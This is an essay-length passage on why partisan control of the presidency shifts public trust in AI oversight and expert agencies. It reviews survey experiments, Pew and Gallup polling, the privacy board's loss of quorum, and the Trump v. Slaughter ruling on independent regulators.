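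Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans and showed them six real state ballot proposals. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could choose which politicians to mention without deceiving anyone. For a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado, for example, one version listed two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents. People said how likely they were to vote for a proposal, then saw the politicians and a short argument for or against it, in random order, and answered again.

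An endorsement from a person's own party changed voting intentions more than twice as much as a supporting argument did. People also rated an argument about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when it agreed with what they already thought. Many researchers would take both results as signs of motivated reasoning, but the endorsement did not matter more when it came first. The estimated difference was 1 point in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out a substantial effect. People also did not remember arguments better when the arguments suited their party.

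In a second experiment, the researchers left out the politicians and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing in favour were about 7 points more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than people arguing against. Among those who learned it beforehand, the difference was almost 12 points. Knowing their side in advance apparently changed how people read the information.

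Little and Nunnari conclude that people are more prone to motivated reasoning when they argue about politics than when they only think about it. If so, politicians and activists may be more biased than ordinary voters, since they argue so much. A member of Congress who has to defend a surveillance programme on television could come to see it more favourably than her voters do.

At least for ballot proposals, this is good evidence against the last step of the loyalty explanation, in which people weigh evidence to suit their party, but it is much weaker evidence against loyalty itself. A person who always votes with her party would respond strongly to an endorsement and not care about the order, just as the participants did. Little and Nunnari suggest, more charitably, that people sincerely believe their party tends to support better policies, and the experiment can't show which interpretation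 is right. They also acknowledge that the test would miss someone whose loyalty shaped her beliefs before the experiment and who then weighed the new information correctly.

That limitation matters for AI oversight because almost everyone knows who is president before hearing about a particular programme. People also feel less strongly about Colorado's voting system than about Trump or Obama. A closer test would tell some participants which president had run an AI surveillance programme before describing its successes and abuses, and tell others only afterwards.

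Other evidence suggests that people do distort information when they care more about the answer. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked people to answer numerical questions with a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, and judged whether the message was true or fake. Since they thought both directions equally likely, the direction should not have affected how much they trusted the message. Yet people trusted messages more when the messages supported their political side. Their beliefs about the answers also moved further apart, even though the messages gave them no reason to change their minds.

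Little and Nunnari used ordinary political arguments because few real-life messages are constructed like Thaler's. But partisans badly want a particular answer to whether a president is abusing his power, so that question is probably closer to Thaler's than to a ballot proposal with supporters in both parties. Thaler also found that real information limits how far bias distorts people's beliefs.

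### Whether people mean their answers

Poll results could also reverse without anyone changing their mind, through expressive responding, in which people answer a survey to support their side, whatever they believe. A Democrat who privately thinks AI regulation is no worse under Trump might still tell a pollster she has no confidence in it, to criticise him.

Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, tested whether people misstate their economic views to support their party. Dolan (2025) describes the experiment in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. In April and May 2025, soon after Democrats and Republicans had swapped opinions of the economy, Graham asked more than 2,800 people to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published, so nobody could look them up. He randomly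 offered some of them $2 for a correct answer, and they would reduce their chance of winning it if they gave a prediction they didn't believe to support their party.

Without the bonus, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary.) People offered the bonus tried harder, spending longer on the questions and looking up more information, but the gap between the parties was still 0.38, a difference from 0.44 small enough to be due to chance.

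Democrats and Republicans therefore seem to have meant most of what they said about the economy. The same may be true of surveillance and AI, but Graham warns against generalising. Payments reduced partisan gaps in some earlier studies, but about 40% of published estimates show no effect. A sincere belief can also be unreasonable, since biased people believe their own conclusions. The experiment makes it less likely that the reversals are only pretence, but it doesn't show whether loyalty or fear of misuse causes them.

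Researchers could adapt Graham's method to expected misuse by asking people to bet on figures that the government will publish later, such as the number of times the FBI searches Section 702 data for Americans' information. If Democrats still predicted many more searches than Republicans did when money was at stake, their fear would probably be sincere, and the published number would show which party was closer. A search isn't necessarily an abuse, so a count of violations found by a court or an inspector would be better if the government released one.

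### Bias about AI without party loyalty

People can also misread evidence about AI for reasons unrelated to party. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, gave Germans small tables of results and asked which of two methods performed better. In one table, 348 residents were satisfied and 98 dissatisfied with how human clerks had handled their parking permits, while 202 were satisfied and 41 dissatisfied with an AI system. The clerks satisfied more residents, but the AI system satisfied a larger share, 83% compared with 78%. Other participants saw the numbers reversed, with the clerks doing better, or saw the same figures for two unnamed towns.

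In the parking experiment, which had 1,692 participants, people's attitudes to AI made no difference to whether they answered correctly for the unnamed towns. When the table mentioned AI, people whose attitudes strongly agreed with the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than people who saw the unnamed towns, and people whose attitudes strongly conflicted with it were more than 20 points less likely. In a second study with 2,464 people, the effect was similarly strong for the safety of self-driving cars. For predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, conflicting attitudes made people less accurate, but agreeing attitudes didn't make them more accurate.

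This bias comes from people's earlier views of AI, not from their party. Hemesath and Tepe measured people's hopes and fears about the technology and whether they wanted the government to regulate it more strictly. Wanting stricter regulation had a clear effect only on the question about prisoners. The bias didn't vary substantially with political ideology. Hemesath and Tepe did not tell participants which party had introduced a system.

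Confusion may explain part of the effect's size. Only 52% of people answered the parking question correctly when it mentioned AI and clerks, which is about the rate expected from guessing. People who can't work out a table may fall back on what they already believe, which is less irrational than understanding the table and rejecting the answer.

In the United States, this kind of bias can't explain much of the reversal in confidence in AI regulation. Republicans and Democrats were similarly concerned about AI by mid-2025, so the bias should have affected them about equally. But if attitudes to AI become more partisan, they could start interpreting the same safety test differently, even if they know nothing about who ran it.

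### When loyalty exaggerates fear

The two explanations can be true of the same person. The Democrat in the earlier example puts the probability of misuse under a Republican president at 20%. If the real figure were 8%, and she knew it, she would calculate an expected harm of 8 and accept the programme. She applies the rule correctly, but her dislike of Republicans has made her overestimate the probability, so party loyalty is the reason she changes sides.

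Polarization Research Lab's *Lab Results Reveal Interesting Insights on Democratic Norms* (2022) found that members of both parties dramatically overestimated the other side's support for breaches of democratic norms. Only about 8% of Democrats, for instance, wanted to reduce voting options for Republicans, and most people who supported any breach supported only one or two. But these figures are about voters, and officials control surveillance. A president can abuse a power even if few of his supporters want him to, so someone who overestimates Republican voters' support for abuses may still be right to fear them from a Republican administration.

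Several experiments with different designs have found that people judge the same act by which party gains from it, so the evidence for this is strong. It is much less clear how often people do this by distorting the facts. None of these experiments varied the danger of misuse separately from the party in charge, so they cannot show how much of the control effect on surveillance or AI comes from loyalty and how much from fear. An experiment could separate the two by describing the same AI programme under a Democratic or a Republican president, with or without a strict legal limit on whom officials may target. If the limit made the control effect much smaller, fear of misuse would be a large part of the cause. If people still reacted as strongly to the president's party with the limit in place, loyalty would be the better explanation.

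If party loyalty causes the distrust, the remedy is to change the cues that link AI oversight to a party. A government could keep the president's name out of announcements about AI testing, which Biden's administration did not do for the AI Safety Institute. Support from some politicians in each party may also help, as it did for the energy law. A legal limit on the programme would do little to reassure someone who dislikes it only because the other party runs it.

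If people fear misuse, a limit addresses their concern directly. A safeguard that cut the probability of misuse by 60% would reduce the Democrat's expected harm under a Republican president from 20 to 8. Even if the safeguard lowered the programme's benefit from 10 to 9, she would support the programme under either party. If her fear is exaggerated, regular reports on how officials use the programme might correct it without new limits, provided she trusts whoever writes them. If her fear is accurate, an endorsement from politicians in both parties could do harm by persuading her to accept a programme she was right to oppose.

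## How distrust of a president spreads to expert agencies

A report on how officials use a surveillance programme, or on whether an AI model is dangerous, reassures people only if they trust the experts who wrote it. Many of these experts are career officials who stay in their jobs when the president changes. But an experiment about spraying orange trees suggests that trust in their findings depends partly on who is president, even when the science is identical.

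### The citrus experiment

Citrus greening is an incurable bacterial disease spread by insects. Florida's citrus production has fallen by 90% since the disease arrived there in 2005. On 12 January 2021, eight days before Trump's first term ended, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, allowed growers to spray their trees with streptomycin, an antibiotic that doctors also prescribe. Campaign groups sued in March, after Biden had become president, and his EPA defended the decision in court with the same scientific evidence.

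Because of this overlap, Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, could truthfully tell people that the EPA had defended spraying under Trump or under Biden, without changing anything else. In April and May 2024, they recruited 5,566 Democrats through an online survey platform and randomly assigned 40% to a Biden version, 40% to a Trump version and 20% to a control group.

Everyone read about the disease and the spraying. The Biden and Trump groups then read opponents' arguments that the European Union and Brazil don't allow the practice, that it may help bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and that exposure may affect people's health. Next, they read that the EPA "under the administration of" Biden or Trump had provided evidence that spraying posed little risk, beside a photo of that president. Both groups then read the same five statements backed by EPA scientists.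 The control group saw neither the opponents' arguments nor the EPA's defence.

In the Biden group, 28.6% wanted spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1% in the Trump group. This 7.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Trust in the EPA's scientific evaluation was 0.37 standard deviations lower in the Trump group, although both groups had read the same evaluation.

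Participants could also act on their opinions by donating any part of a $1 bonus to the United States Public Interest Research Group, a nonpartisan organisation that had joined the lawsuit against spraying. The Biden group gave 34.3% of the bonus on average and the Trump group 39.4%. People who give their own money to oppose a policy are probably sincere, but the difference was only about 5 cents, and some Democrats may have given that much just to express their dislike of Trump.

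The president's name had no overall effect on what people would pay for orange juice. At least three days after the first survey, Burnitt and colleagues invited the participants who drank orange juice to what looked like an unrelated survey about grocery shops, run by a different university. They offered a choice between an $8 gift card for orange juice and various amounts of cash. The card was worth $1.69 on average to the Trump group, $1.61 to the Biden group and $1.64 to the control group, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment was precise enough to rule out that Trump's name lowered the card's average value by more than 5 cents.

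Occasional juice drinkers seemed to react more negatively to Trump's name than frequent drinkers did, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.084). Most people apparently distrusted the approval without distrusting the juice, or had stopped thinking about it by the time of the second survey. People might treat AI products the same way, using a chatbot every day while doubting the regulator that approved it.

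### Why support fell

In the control group, 46.9% wanted spraying to stay legal, according to a footnote in an earlier version of the paper by Burnitt and colleagues. Support was 18 points lower among people who read both sides' arguments with Biden's name attached, and a further 7.5 points lower among those who saw Trump's name. Hearing about the risks lowered support much more than the choice of president did, and even an EPA run by the participants' own party couldn't fully reassure them. Their concern isn't unreasonable, since the EPA had rated the risk of antibiotic resistance as "medium" and had approved spraying for only seven years, on condition that someone monitored resistance.

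None of the groups read both sides' arguments without a president's name, so the 7.5-point difference could come from Biden's name raising support, Trump's lowering it, or both. The donations don't show which, because the control group hadn't heard about the risks. The Biden group gave about as much as the control group (34.3% and 34.8%), and the Trump group gave more. This could mean that only Trump's name mattered, or that hearing about the risks made people want to give more and Biden's name made them want to give less.

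Participants expected the president's name to influence other people more than it influenced them. Burnitt and colleagues paid a small bonus for accurate guesses about how many Democrats supported spraying. The average guess was 52% among participants who had read about Biden's EPA and 34% among those who had read about Trump's. That gap of 18 points was larger than the actual difference in support, which was 7.5 points, and both guesses were too high. For Republican support, the guesses were 64% in the Biden group and 77% in the Trump group. Participants seem to have assumed that almost any regulation would split the parties according to who was president.

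Fear of being targeted may explain much of the reversal on surveillance, but it can't explain these results, because a president can't use antibiotics in orange production to target the other party. Democrats may have feared that Trump's appointees had pressed the scientists for a favourable answer. Democrats read the same summary of the science in both versions, but had no way to check the work behind it.

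In that case, approval by one president's EPA can be weaker evidence of safety than approval by another's. Suppose a Democrat starts out thinking that spraying is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that any EPA would approve 90% of safe practices. She thinks Biden's EPA would also approve 30% of unsafe ones, and Trump's 60%. After approval under Biden, the odds that spraying is safe are 90 to 30, a probability of 75%. After approval under Trump, they are 90 to 60, a probability of 60%. This 15-point gap involves no partisan motivated reasoning unless dislike of Trump led her to overestimate how many unsafe practices his EPA would approve.

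Concern about Trump's influence is a less complete explanation because both groups read that growers could still spray in December 2023, almost three years into Biden's presidency. Nearly 90% of participants understood that spraying was continuing. A Democrat worried only about political pressure under Trump could have been somewhat reassured by this, since Biden's officials had had plenty of time to stop it. But she might instead have reasoned that governments rarely get round to reversing minor decisions.

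### How the news links agencies to presidents

The experiment told people which president to think of. Burnitt and colleagues suggest that in ordinary life, television news is one place people learn this. They searched transcripts of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC from 2009 to 2024 for the 20 agencies that these channels mentioned most. Programmes also named the current or previous administration in 37% of cases when they mentioned a regulation by one of the agencies, compared with 25% when they mentioned an agency but no regulation. The pattern was similar on all three channels, despite their different politics.

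Burnitt and colleagues consider 37% very high because they looked for both mentions in the same 15-second transcript clip. But they also combined the clips from each programme and day before calculating the percentages, so some of the mentions may have been further apart.

| Agency | Cases mentioning a regulation that also named an administration |
|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | 60% |
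| EPA | 53% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 49% |
| Federal Reserve | 32% |
| Food and Drug Administration | 31% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 23% |
| Federal Trade Commission | 16% |

The average was 40% for the agencies that Burnitt and colleagues class as executive and 34% for those they class as independent. Their independent group includes the EPA, whose head the president can dismiss at will. Without the EPA, that group's average is about 30%, and most of the remaining cases concern the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Viewers may therefore hear somewhat less about the president when the news is about a regulator that is more legally independent of him. But the subjects also differ, since stock markets and mergers usually cause less party conflict than immigration and pollution.

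These figures show that the party cue is common, and the experiment shows that it can change opinions when people read it next to a photograph of the president. The study didn't test how people rate an agency after watching a news programme, so a passing mention on television could have a much smaller effect. Familiarity probably matters too. Participants rated their prior familiarity with the spraying policy at about 15 on a 100-point scale, and had few existing opinions that might have weakened the effect of a president's name. Most people reading about the government's AI testing centre would be in the same position.

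### Who and what the study left out

Burnitt and colleagues recruited only Democrats because the survey platform did not have enough Republicans for a study of this size. The 7.5 points are therefore only the Democratic half of a control effect. If Republicans reacted equally strongly in the other direction, the full effect would also be 7.5 points, and if they didn't react at all, it would be 3.75. Republicans may well react less, because they trusted the agency less to begin with. Under Biden, 73% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans viewed the EPA favourably, according to the Pew Research Center. But Republicans could also be pleasantly surprised to learn that Trump's officials had approved something that environmental groups opposed.

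The participants were also firm partisans. On a 100-point scale, they rated their support for Democrats in Congress at 87.5 and their willingness to vote for Trump at 5.2. Their trust in the EPA might have fallen less under a less divisive Republican president, so the result is stronger evidence about Trump and Biden than about the two parties in general.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on the EPA's own reputation. Burnitt and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to read "the relevant regulatory agency" instead of the EPA's name. These participants would probably have thought of a food or health agency, yet the president's name mattered about as much. It also made no difference whether the photo showed the president alone or shaking hands with the head of the EPA.

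The experiment can't show whether more independence would reduce distrust. In the earlier version of the paper, Burnitt and colleagues presented the result as occurring despite the EPA's independence, and in the later one they argue that it strengthens the case for making agencies more independent. But the EPA lacks the most relevant protection, since a president can replace its head at any time, and the experiment only compared two presidents in charge of that same agency. People might distrust a protected agency less, or they might not know or care about the legal difference.

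In October 2025, nine months into Trump's second term, Burnitt and colleagues registered another study of the same spraying policy. They planned to ask about trust in several agencies first, to see whether people who already trust regulators react less to the president's name. A later survey, disguised as a test of political knowledge, would check whether participants remembered which president had issued the rule and whether their trust still differed. They again planned to recruit only Democrats, about 1,050 in total. With roughly 350 in each of the Biden and Trump groups, a difference of 7.5 points would have a margin of error of more than 6 points, so this study would measure the effect less precisely than the first did.

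### The CDC, the FBI and the Federal Reserve

Polls about named agencies cover both Republicans and Democrats. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans’ Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound as Democrats’ Views Shift* (2025) uses the same question to compare the shares of each party that viewed agencies favourably in 2024, under Biden, and in August 2025, under Trump. The table also includes the National Park Service, for which Pew reported party figures in both periods.

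| Agency viewed favourably | Republicans: under Biden, then Trump | Democrats: under Biden, then Trump | Control effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | 41, then 68 | 57, then 26 | 29 |
| Department of Justice | 33, then 51 | 55, then 28 | 22.5 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 33, then 51 | 68, then 47 | 19.5 |
| CDC | 33, then 40 | 78, then 69 | 8 |
| Federal Reserve | 35, then 41 | about 60, then 60 | about 3 |
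| National Park Service | 75, then 78 | 80, then 79 | 2 |

If Pew's earlier samples were about as large as the 3,554 people it surveyed in 2025, the margin of error on each control effect is about 3 points. The effects for the Federal Reserve and the National Park Service may be due to chance, but the others are clearly real. The control effect for Pew's question about confidence in the government to regulate AI is 14.5 points, between those for the Department of Health and Human Services and the CDC.

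Comparing those two is most useful for AI oversight, because the CDC is part of the department. The same president and health secretary were in charge of both, yet opinion of the department changed more than twice as much. Americans had known the CDC well since the Covid pandemic, and many had made up their minds about it. The government's AI testing centre is also part of a larger department but has no such reputation, so a new president may change opinion of it more than opinion of the CDC changed.

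One party can distrust an agency even if its control effect is small. Averaged over the two presidents, Democrats were 37 points more favourable to the CDC than Republicans. Even with Trump in charge, only 40% of Republicans viewed it favourably. The National Park Service has a small control effect and the approval of at least three-quarters of each party, but it rarely has to tell people or companies to do something they oppose, which an AI regulator would have to do regularly.

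The Federal Reserve's result fits the idea that legal distance from the president protects an agency's reputation. Jerome Powell chaired it under both Biden and Trump, so control of it had not really changed hands in January 2025. But Trump had also been criticising Powell, which probably kept some Republicans from viewing the institution more favourably. The table includes only one such agency, so it is impossible to tell these explanations apart.

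Pew describes the changes by party in views of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) as similar in size to those for the Justice Department. JNS's *Improving GOP views of US agencies maybe tied to Trump admin* gives Pew's figures for Republicans. The share with a favourable view of the FBI rose from 38% in 2023 to 54% in 2025. Among all adults, it fell from 52% to 48% over the same period (Pew Research Center, 2025). If the two parties each made up about half of the sample, the share among Democrats must have fallen by roughly 24 points. The control effect would then be about 20 points, in line with the figure for the Justice Department.

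In February 2018, during Trump's first term, the Pew Research Center found that Democrats were 23 points more favourable to the FBI than Republicans were, even though the president was a Republican. The FBI was then helping to investigate links between Trump's campaign and Russia. Many voters must have seen it as a check on the president, which would explain its popularity with his opponents. An AI testing centre could also become more popular with the other party if its experts publicly contradicted the president who was supposed to direct them.

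Pew's data can't provide a comparison with the 2021 change of government, because Pew polled by telephone until 2020 and online from 2023, when it also began to offer "not sure" as an answer. Its older polls do show that each party's supporters thought better of the Justice and Homeland Security departments when their own party held the presidency, though the gaps were smaller than they are now. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) also reports that opinions of federal agencies shifted by party after Biden took office in 2021, much as they did after Trump returned.

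Gallup asks whether an agency is doing an excellent or good job. In September 2025, 31% said this of the CDC, down from 40% a year earlier (Gallup, 2024), and the rating was similarly low in both parties. Yet in August, 69% of Democrats had told Pew that they viewed the CDC favourably. Trump's administration dismissed the CDC's director between the two polls, which may have lowered Democrats' opinions. People can also admire an agency and its scientists while thinking that its current leaders make it do a bad job. A pollster who wants to know whether an AI testing centre could regain the losing party's trust after the next election should ask both whether people view the centre favourably and whether they think it is doing a good job.

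Party control also can't explain the long decline in Gallup's ratings. Trump was president in both 2019 and 2025, but between those polls Democrats became less positive about every agency that Gallup measured both times, and Republicans became more positive about only one, the Department of Homeland Security.

The decline continued in 2026. *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup's ratings of the Defense, State and Justice departments had reached new lows. *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) links the decline to Republicans, whose own party was still running these departments. Pew's results for all adults, given in *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026), were more mixed. Between August 2025 and early October 2026, the share with a favourable view of the CDC fell from 53% to 47%, while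 the FBI's stayed at 48%. A president's supporters give his agencies some extra trust, but they can withdraw it while he is still in office.

### An experiment on an AI regulator

The AI experiments by Lundgren and Tallberg and by Hemesath and Tepe didn't mention a party in charge, so they can't show what happens to trust in an AI regulator when people learn which president controls it.

The citrus study's design could be adapted to AI oversight fairly easily. Researchers could look for a test that the government's AI testing centre used under both Biden and Trump, such as one for whether a model can help with cyberattacks, so that they could truthfully link it to either president. All participants would read the same result and the same criticisms of the test. One group would read about Biden's testing centre, another about Trump's, and a third would see no president's name. Comparing the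 first two groups with the third, which the citrus study lacked, would show whether one president's name raises trust or the other's lowers it.

Researchers would need equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans to calculate a control effect. They should also measure legitimacy, for instance by asking people whether the next government should close the centre.

They could also vary whether the president can dismiss the centre's director. In *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy*, Mazepus and Rimkutė used a survey experiment to study how an agency's independence affects how legitimate citizens consider it. Varying the director's independence along with the president's name would test directly whether protection from dismissal reduces the distrust that Burnitt and colleagues found.

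Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the president's name affects members of both parties as much as it affected Democrats in the citrus experiment, and protection from dismissal halves that effect. Researchers would need roughly 20,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction with a yes-or-no question. If they combined several graded answers into an index, as Burnitt and colleagues did, about 4,000 would be enough, fewer than the citrus study recruited.

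## Independent boards and shared appointments

Legislators have long tried to limit the ruling party's influence over regulators by putting a board in charge instead of a single presidential appointee. Congress did this with railways in 1887 and could do it with AI. The usual safeguards are staggered fixed terms, seats for both parties, protection from dismissal, career staff and separate funding. Some change who makes the decisions, while others leave the president in control of an agency that only looks independent.

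### What each device changes

When a board's terms are staggered, only a few end at a time, so a new president inherits most of the members. On a board of n seats with terms of L years, about n × t / L terms end during a president's t years in office. The table applies this to three American boards.

| Board | Seats and length of term | Seats expiring in four years | Seats needed for a majority |
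|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | 5 seats, 6 years | 3.3 | 3 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 5 seats, 7 years | 2.9 | 3 |
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 seats, 14 years | 2 | 4 |

The Federal Reserve's terms do change who decides, because a president needs eight years to appoint a majority if no governor leaves early. The other two boards can change majorities much faster, because a new president's party usually holds two of the five seats and needs only one more. When Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had three Democrats and two Republicans. Its Democratic chair resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, and one appointment by Trump could then give Republicans a majority.

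One party can still control a board that has seats for both. No more than three of the FTC's five commissioners can belong to one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), but those three can outvote the other two. Minority members can still see the evidence and publish a dissent, which matters most when the evidence is classified.

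Requiring four votes out of five would give the board's minority a veto. The Congressional Research Service lists this among Congress's options in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) and warns that it could make an agency slow or unable to act. The Federal Election Commission, which has six members and needs four votes for most decisions, often splits three to three and does nothing. A split vote on an AI board would block a model's release if companies needed the board's approval, but would allow it if companies could release models unless the board objected.

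Protection from dismissal means the president can remove a member only for a reason such as neglect of duty. Fixed terms and party seats depend on this protection, because a president who can dismiss members at will doesn't have to wait for their terms to end or keep the other party's appointees.

Career staff write most of an agency's findings, so they influence what it decides under any president. But the agency's appointed leaders have the final say and can ignore career staff or reassign them. Relying on career scientists also doesn't guarantee trust, as the citrus experiment showed.

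Separate funding protects an agency from Congress more than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget that Congress votes on. But in February 2025, Trump's acting head of the bureau declined its next payment.

### The privacy board after January 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) checks whether the government's counterterrorism efforts respect privacy and civil liberties. Its five members come from both parties, and the president has to work with the other party to fill at least two of the seats. Members can read classified files, which has helped them uncover violations of the rules for Section 702 surveillance.

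Trump pressed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign in January 2025, then dismissed two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The third, the board's chair, was already due to leave, according to The Record. Only one member remained, the Republican Beth Williams. Trump had nominated LeBlanc and Felten in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

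The board needs a quorum of three members to conduct official business. Without a quorum, it could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work that the members had already approved. The rule is meant to stop one or two people from acting for the whole board, but it also gave the president a way to disable the board by dismissing members and not replacing them.

PCLOB's staff kept working, and on 2 April 2026, while Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702, they published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). It has "staff report" on its cover and lists Williams as the only board member. The staff concluded that the programme was valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance, but warned that the FBI might be missing threats because it was searching the data for Americans' information too rarely. Nextgov's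 *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) points out that this emphasis was unusual for a body that has historically focused on misuse.

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the report "a BethCLOB report". A spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules the board adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. The staff may have been right about the FBI, whose searches had fallen by more than 95% between 2022 and 2024. But no Democratic member had seen the classified evidence and then signed the report or dissented from it. A Democratic voter therefore had less reason to believe the report than if a full board had reached the same conclusion.

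Williams has defended the board's independence by pointing out that it had been just as short of members before. In a speech quoted in Hendrix's *Watching the Watchers*, she said that one Republican led it in 2017 and 2018, and that two Democrats were its only members in 2021 and 2022. Appointments also stalled under Bush and Obama because the parties didn't cooperate, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). Vacancies can therefore disable a board even if nobody is dismissed. Dismissals do extra damage because they show the remaining members what could happen to them if they displease the president.

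LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that their dismissals were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). Six weeks later an appeals court suspended that ruling. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2025), three judges noted that the law creating the board doesn't restrict dismissals. They declined to infer a restriction because the board advises the president and Congress and doesn't decide cases as a court would.

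LeBlanc and Felten argued that Congress had meant to protect them from dismissal, since it had given board members fixed terms and deleted a line about serving at the president's "pleasure" (MLex, *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control*, 2025). The appeals court put the case on hold that October to wait for the Supreme Court's decision on the FTC. In November 2026, James was still urging the appeals court to rule for the dismissed members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). Their case would have been much stronger if the law had included a sentence explicitly protecting members from removal.

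### Trump v. Slaughter and the Federal Reserve

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC's law, unlike the privacy board's, restricted dismissal to cases of "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and gave none of the reasons listed in the law.

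On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, judges companies for breaking them and takes companies to court, and the majority considered all of this executive power. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the FTC's commissioners from dismissal. Dozens of similar boards have probably lost their protection too, according to the Congressional Research Service.

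The Federal Reserve kept its protection. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud made by Bill Pulte, the housing regulator. On the same day as the FTC ruling, the Court decided by five votes to four that Cook could stay for now, because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to answer the allegations (Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026)).

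The majority also upheld the law that protects the governors. They compared the Federal Reserve to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the country's early leaders had kept free of full presidential control. They did not decide whether the allegations would justify dismissing Cook. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*. It suggests that other agencies may need a similar precedent from the founding era, which an AI regulator would struggle to find.

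Congress may still be able to protect people who only investigate and report. The majority left room for independent agencies that help Congress with its own work and exercise no executive power. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already works this way. The president chooses its head for a 15-year term from candidates recommended by a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders, but can't dismiss the person afterwards.

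Congress could split AI oversight between an office of its own, which would test models and publish the results, and an agency under the president, which would decide what companies had to do about them. The president would still control enforcement, but he could no longer fire the testers for findings he disliked. The testers would probably have to rely on companies' cooperation, because the power to punish companies for refusing access would look like executive power.

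### Arguments for and against insulation

Supporters of insulation argue that it lets a government make commitments that outlast an election. A company deciding whether to build a secure data centre wants to know whether the security rules will be the same in five years. Supporters also argue that insulation protects expertise, since testing advanced models takes skills that a new minister won't have, and experts may leave if every election puts their jobs at risk. Slaughter told NPR that it was vital for the Supreme Court to preserve her agency's independence, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan had warned earlier in the case that Trump might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", as quoted in the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

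The main argument against insulation is that voters can't remove the people who govern them. Roberts wrote that when officials answer to the president, people know whom to blame and "whom to fire". He added that an agency protected from the president tends to fall under the influence of Congress, and cited an article that Kagan had written before she became a judge. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that campaigns for limited government, complains in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that protected officials could make policy and punish people with "no meaningful check on their power".

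The dissenting judges and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who was in the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power without the protection. If so, the ruling gives the president powers that Congress had not meant him to have, rather than returning to voters a power that Congress took from them. Congress could take those powers back, but the president would probably veto the bill.

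A board that is independent of the president can still be influenced by industry. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often end up controlling their regulators, because a few companies care intensely about the rules while the public hardly notices them. AI seems especially exposed to this because many of the people who know how to test the most capable models have worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. Putting a minister in charge doesn't remove the problem, since politicians face the same lobbying. Bans on moving straight from the regulator to a company would reduce it, but they would also make experts harder to recruit.

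A single profession can also capture a board. In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013), the political scientist Christopher Adolph found that central bankers' earlier careers affected their policies, with former private bankers tending to be tougher on inflation. A board of computer scientists might likewise focus on the failures its members know how to measure and neglect harms to workers or to people the police wrongly identify.

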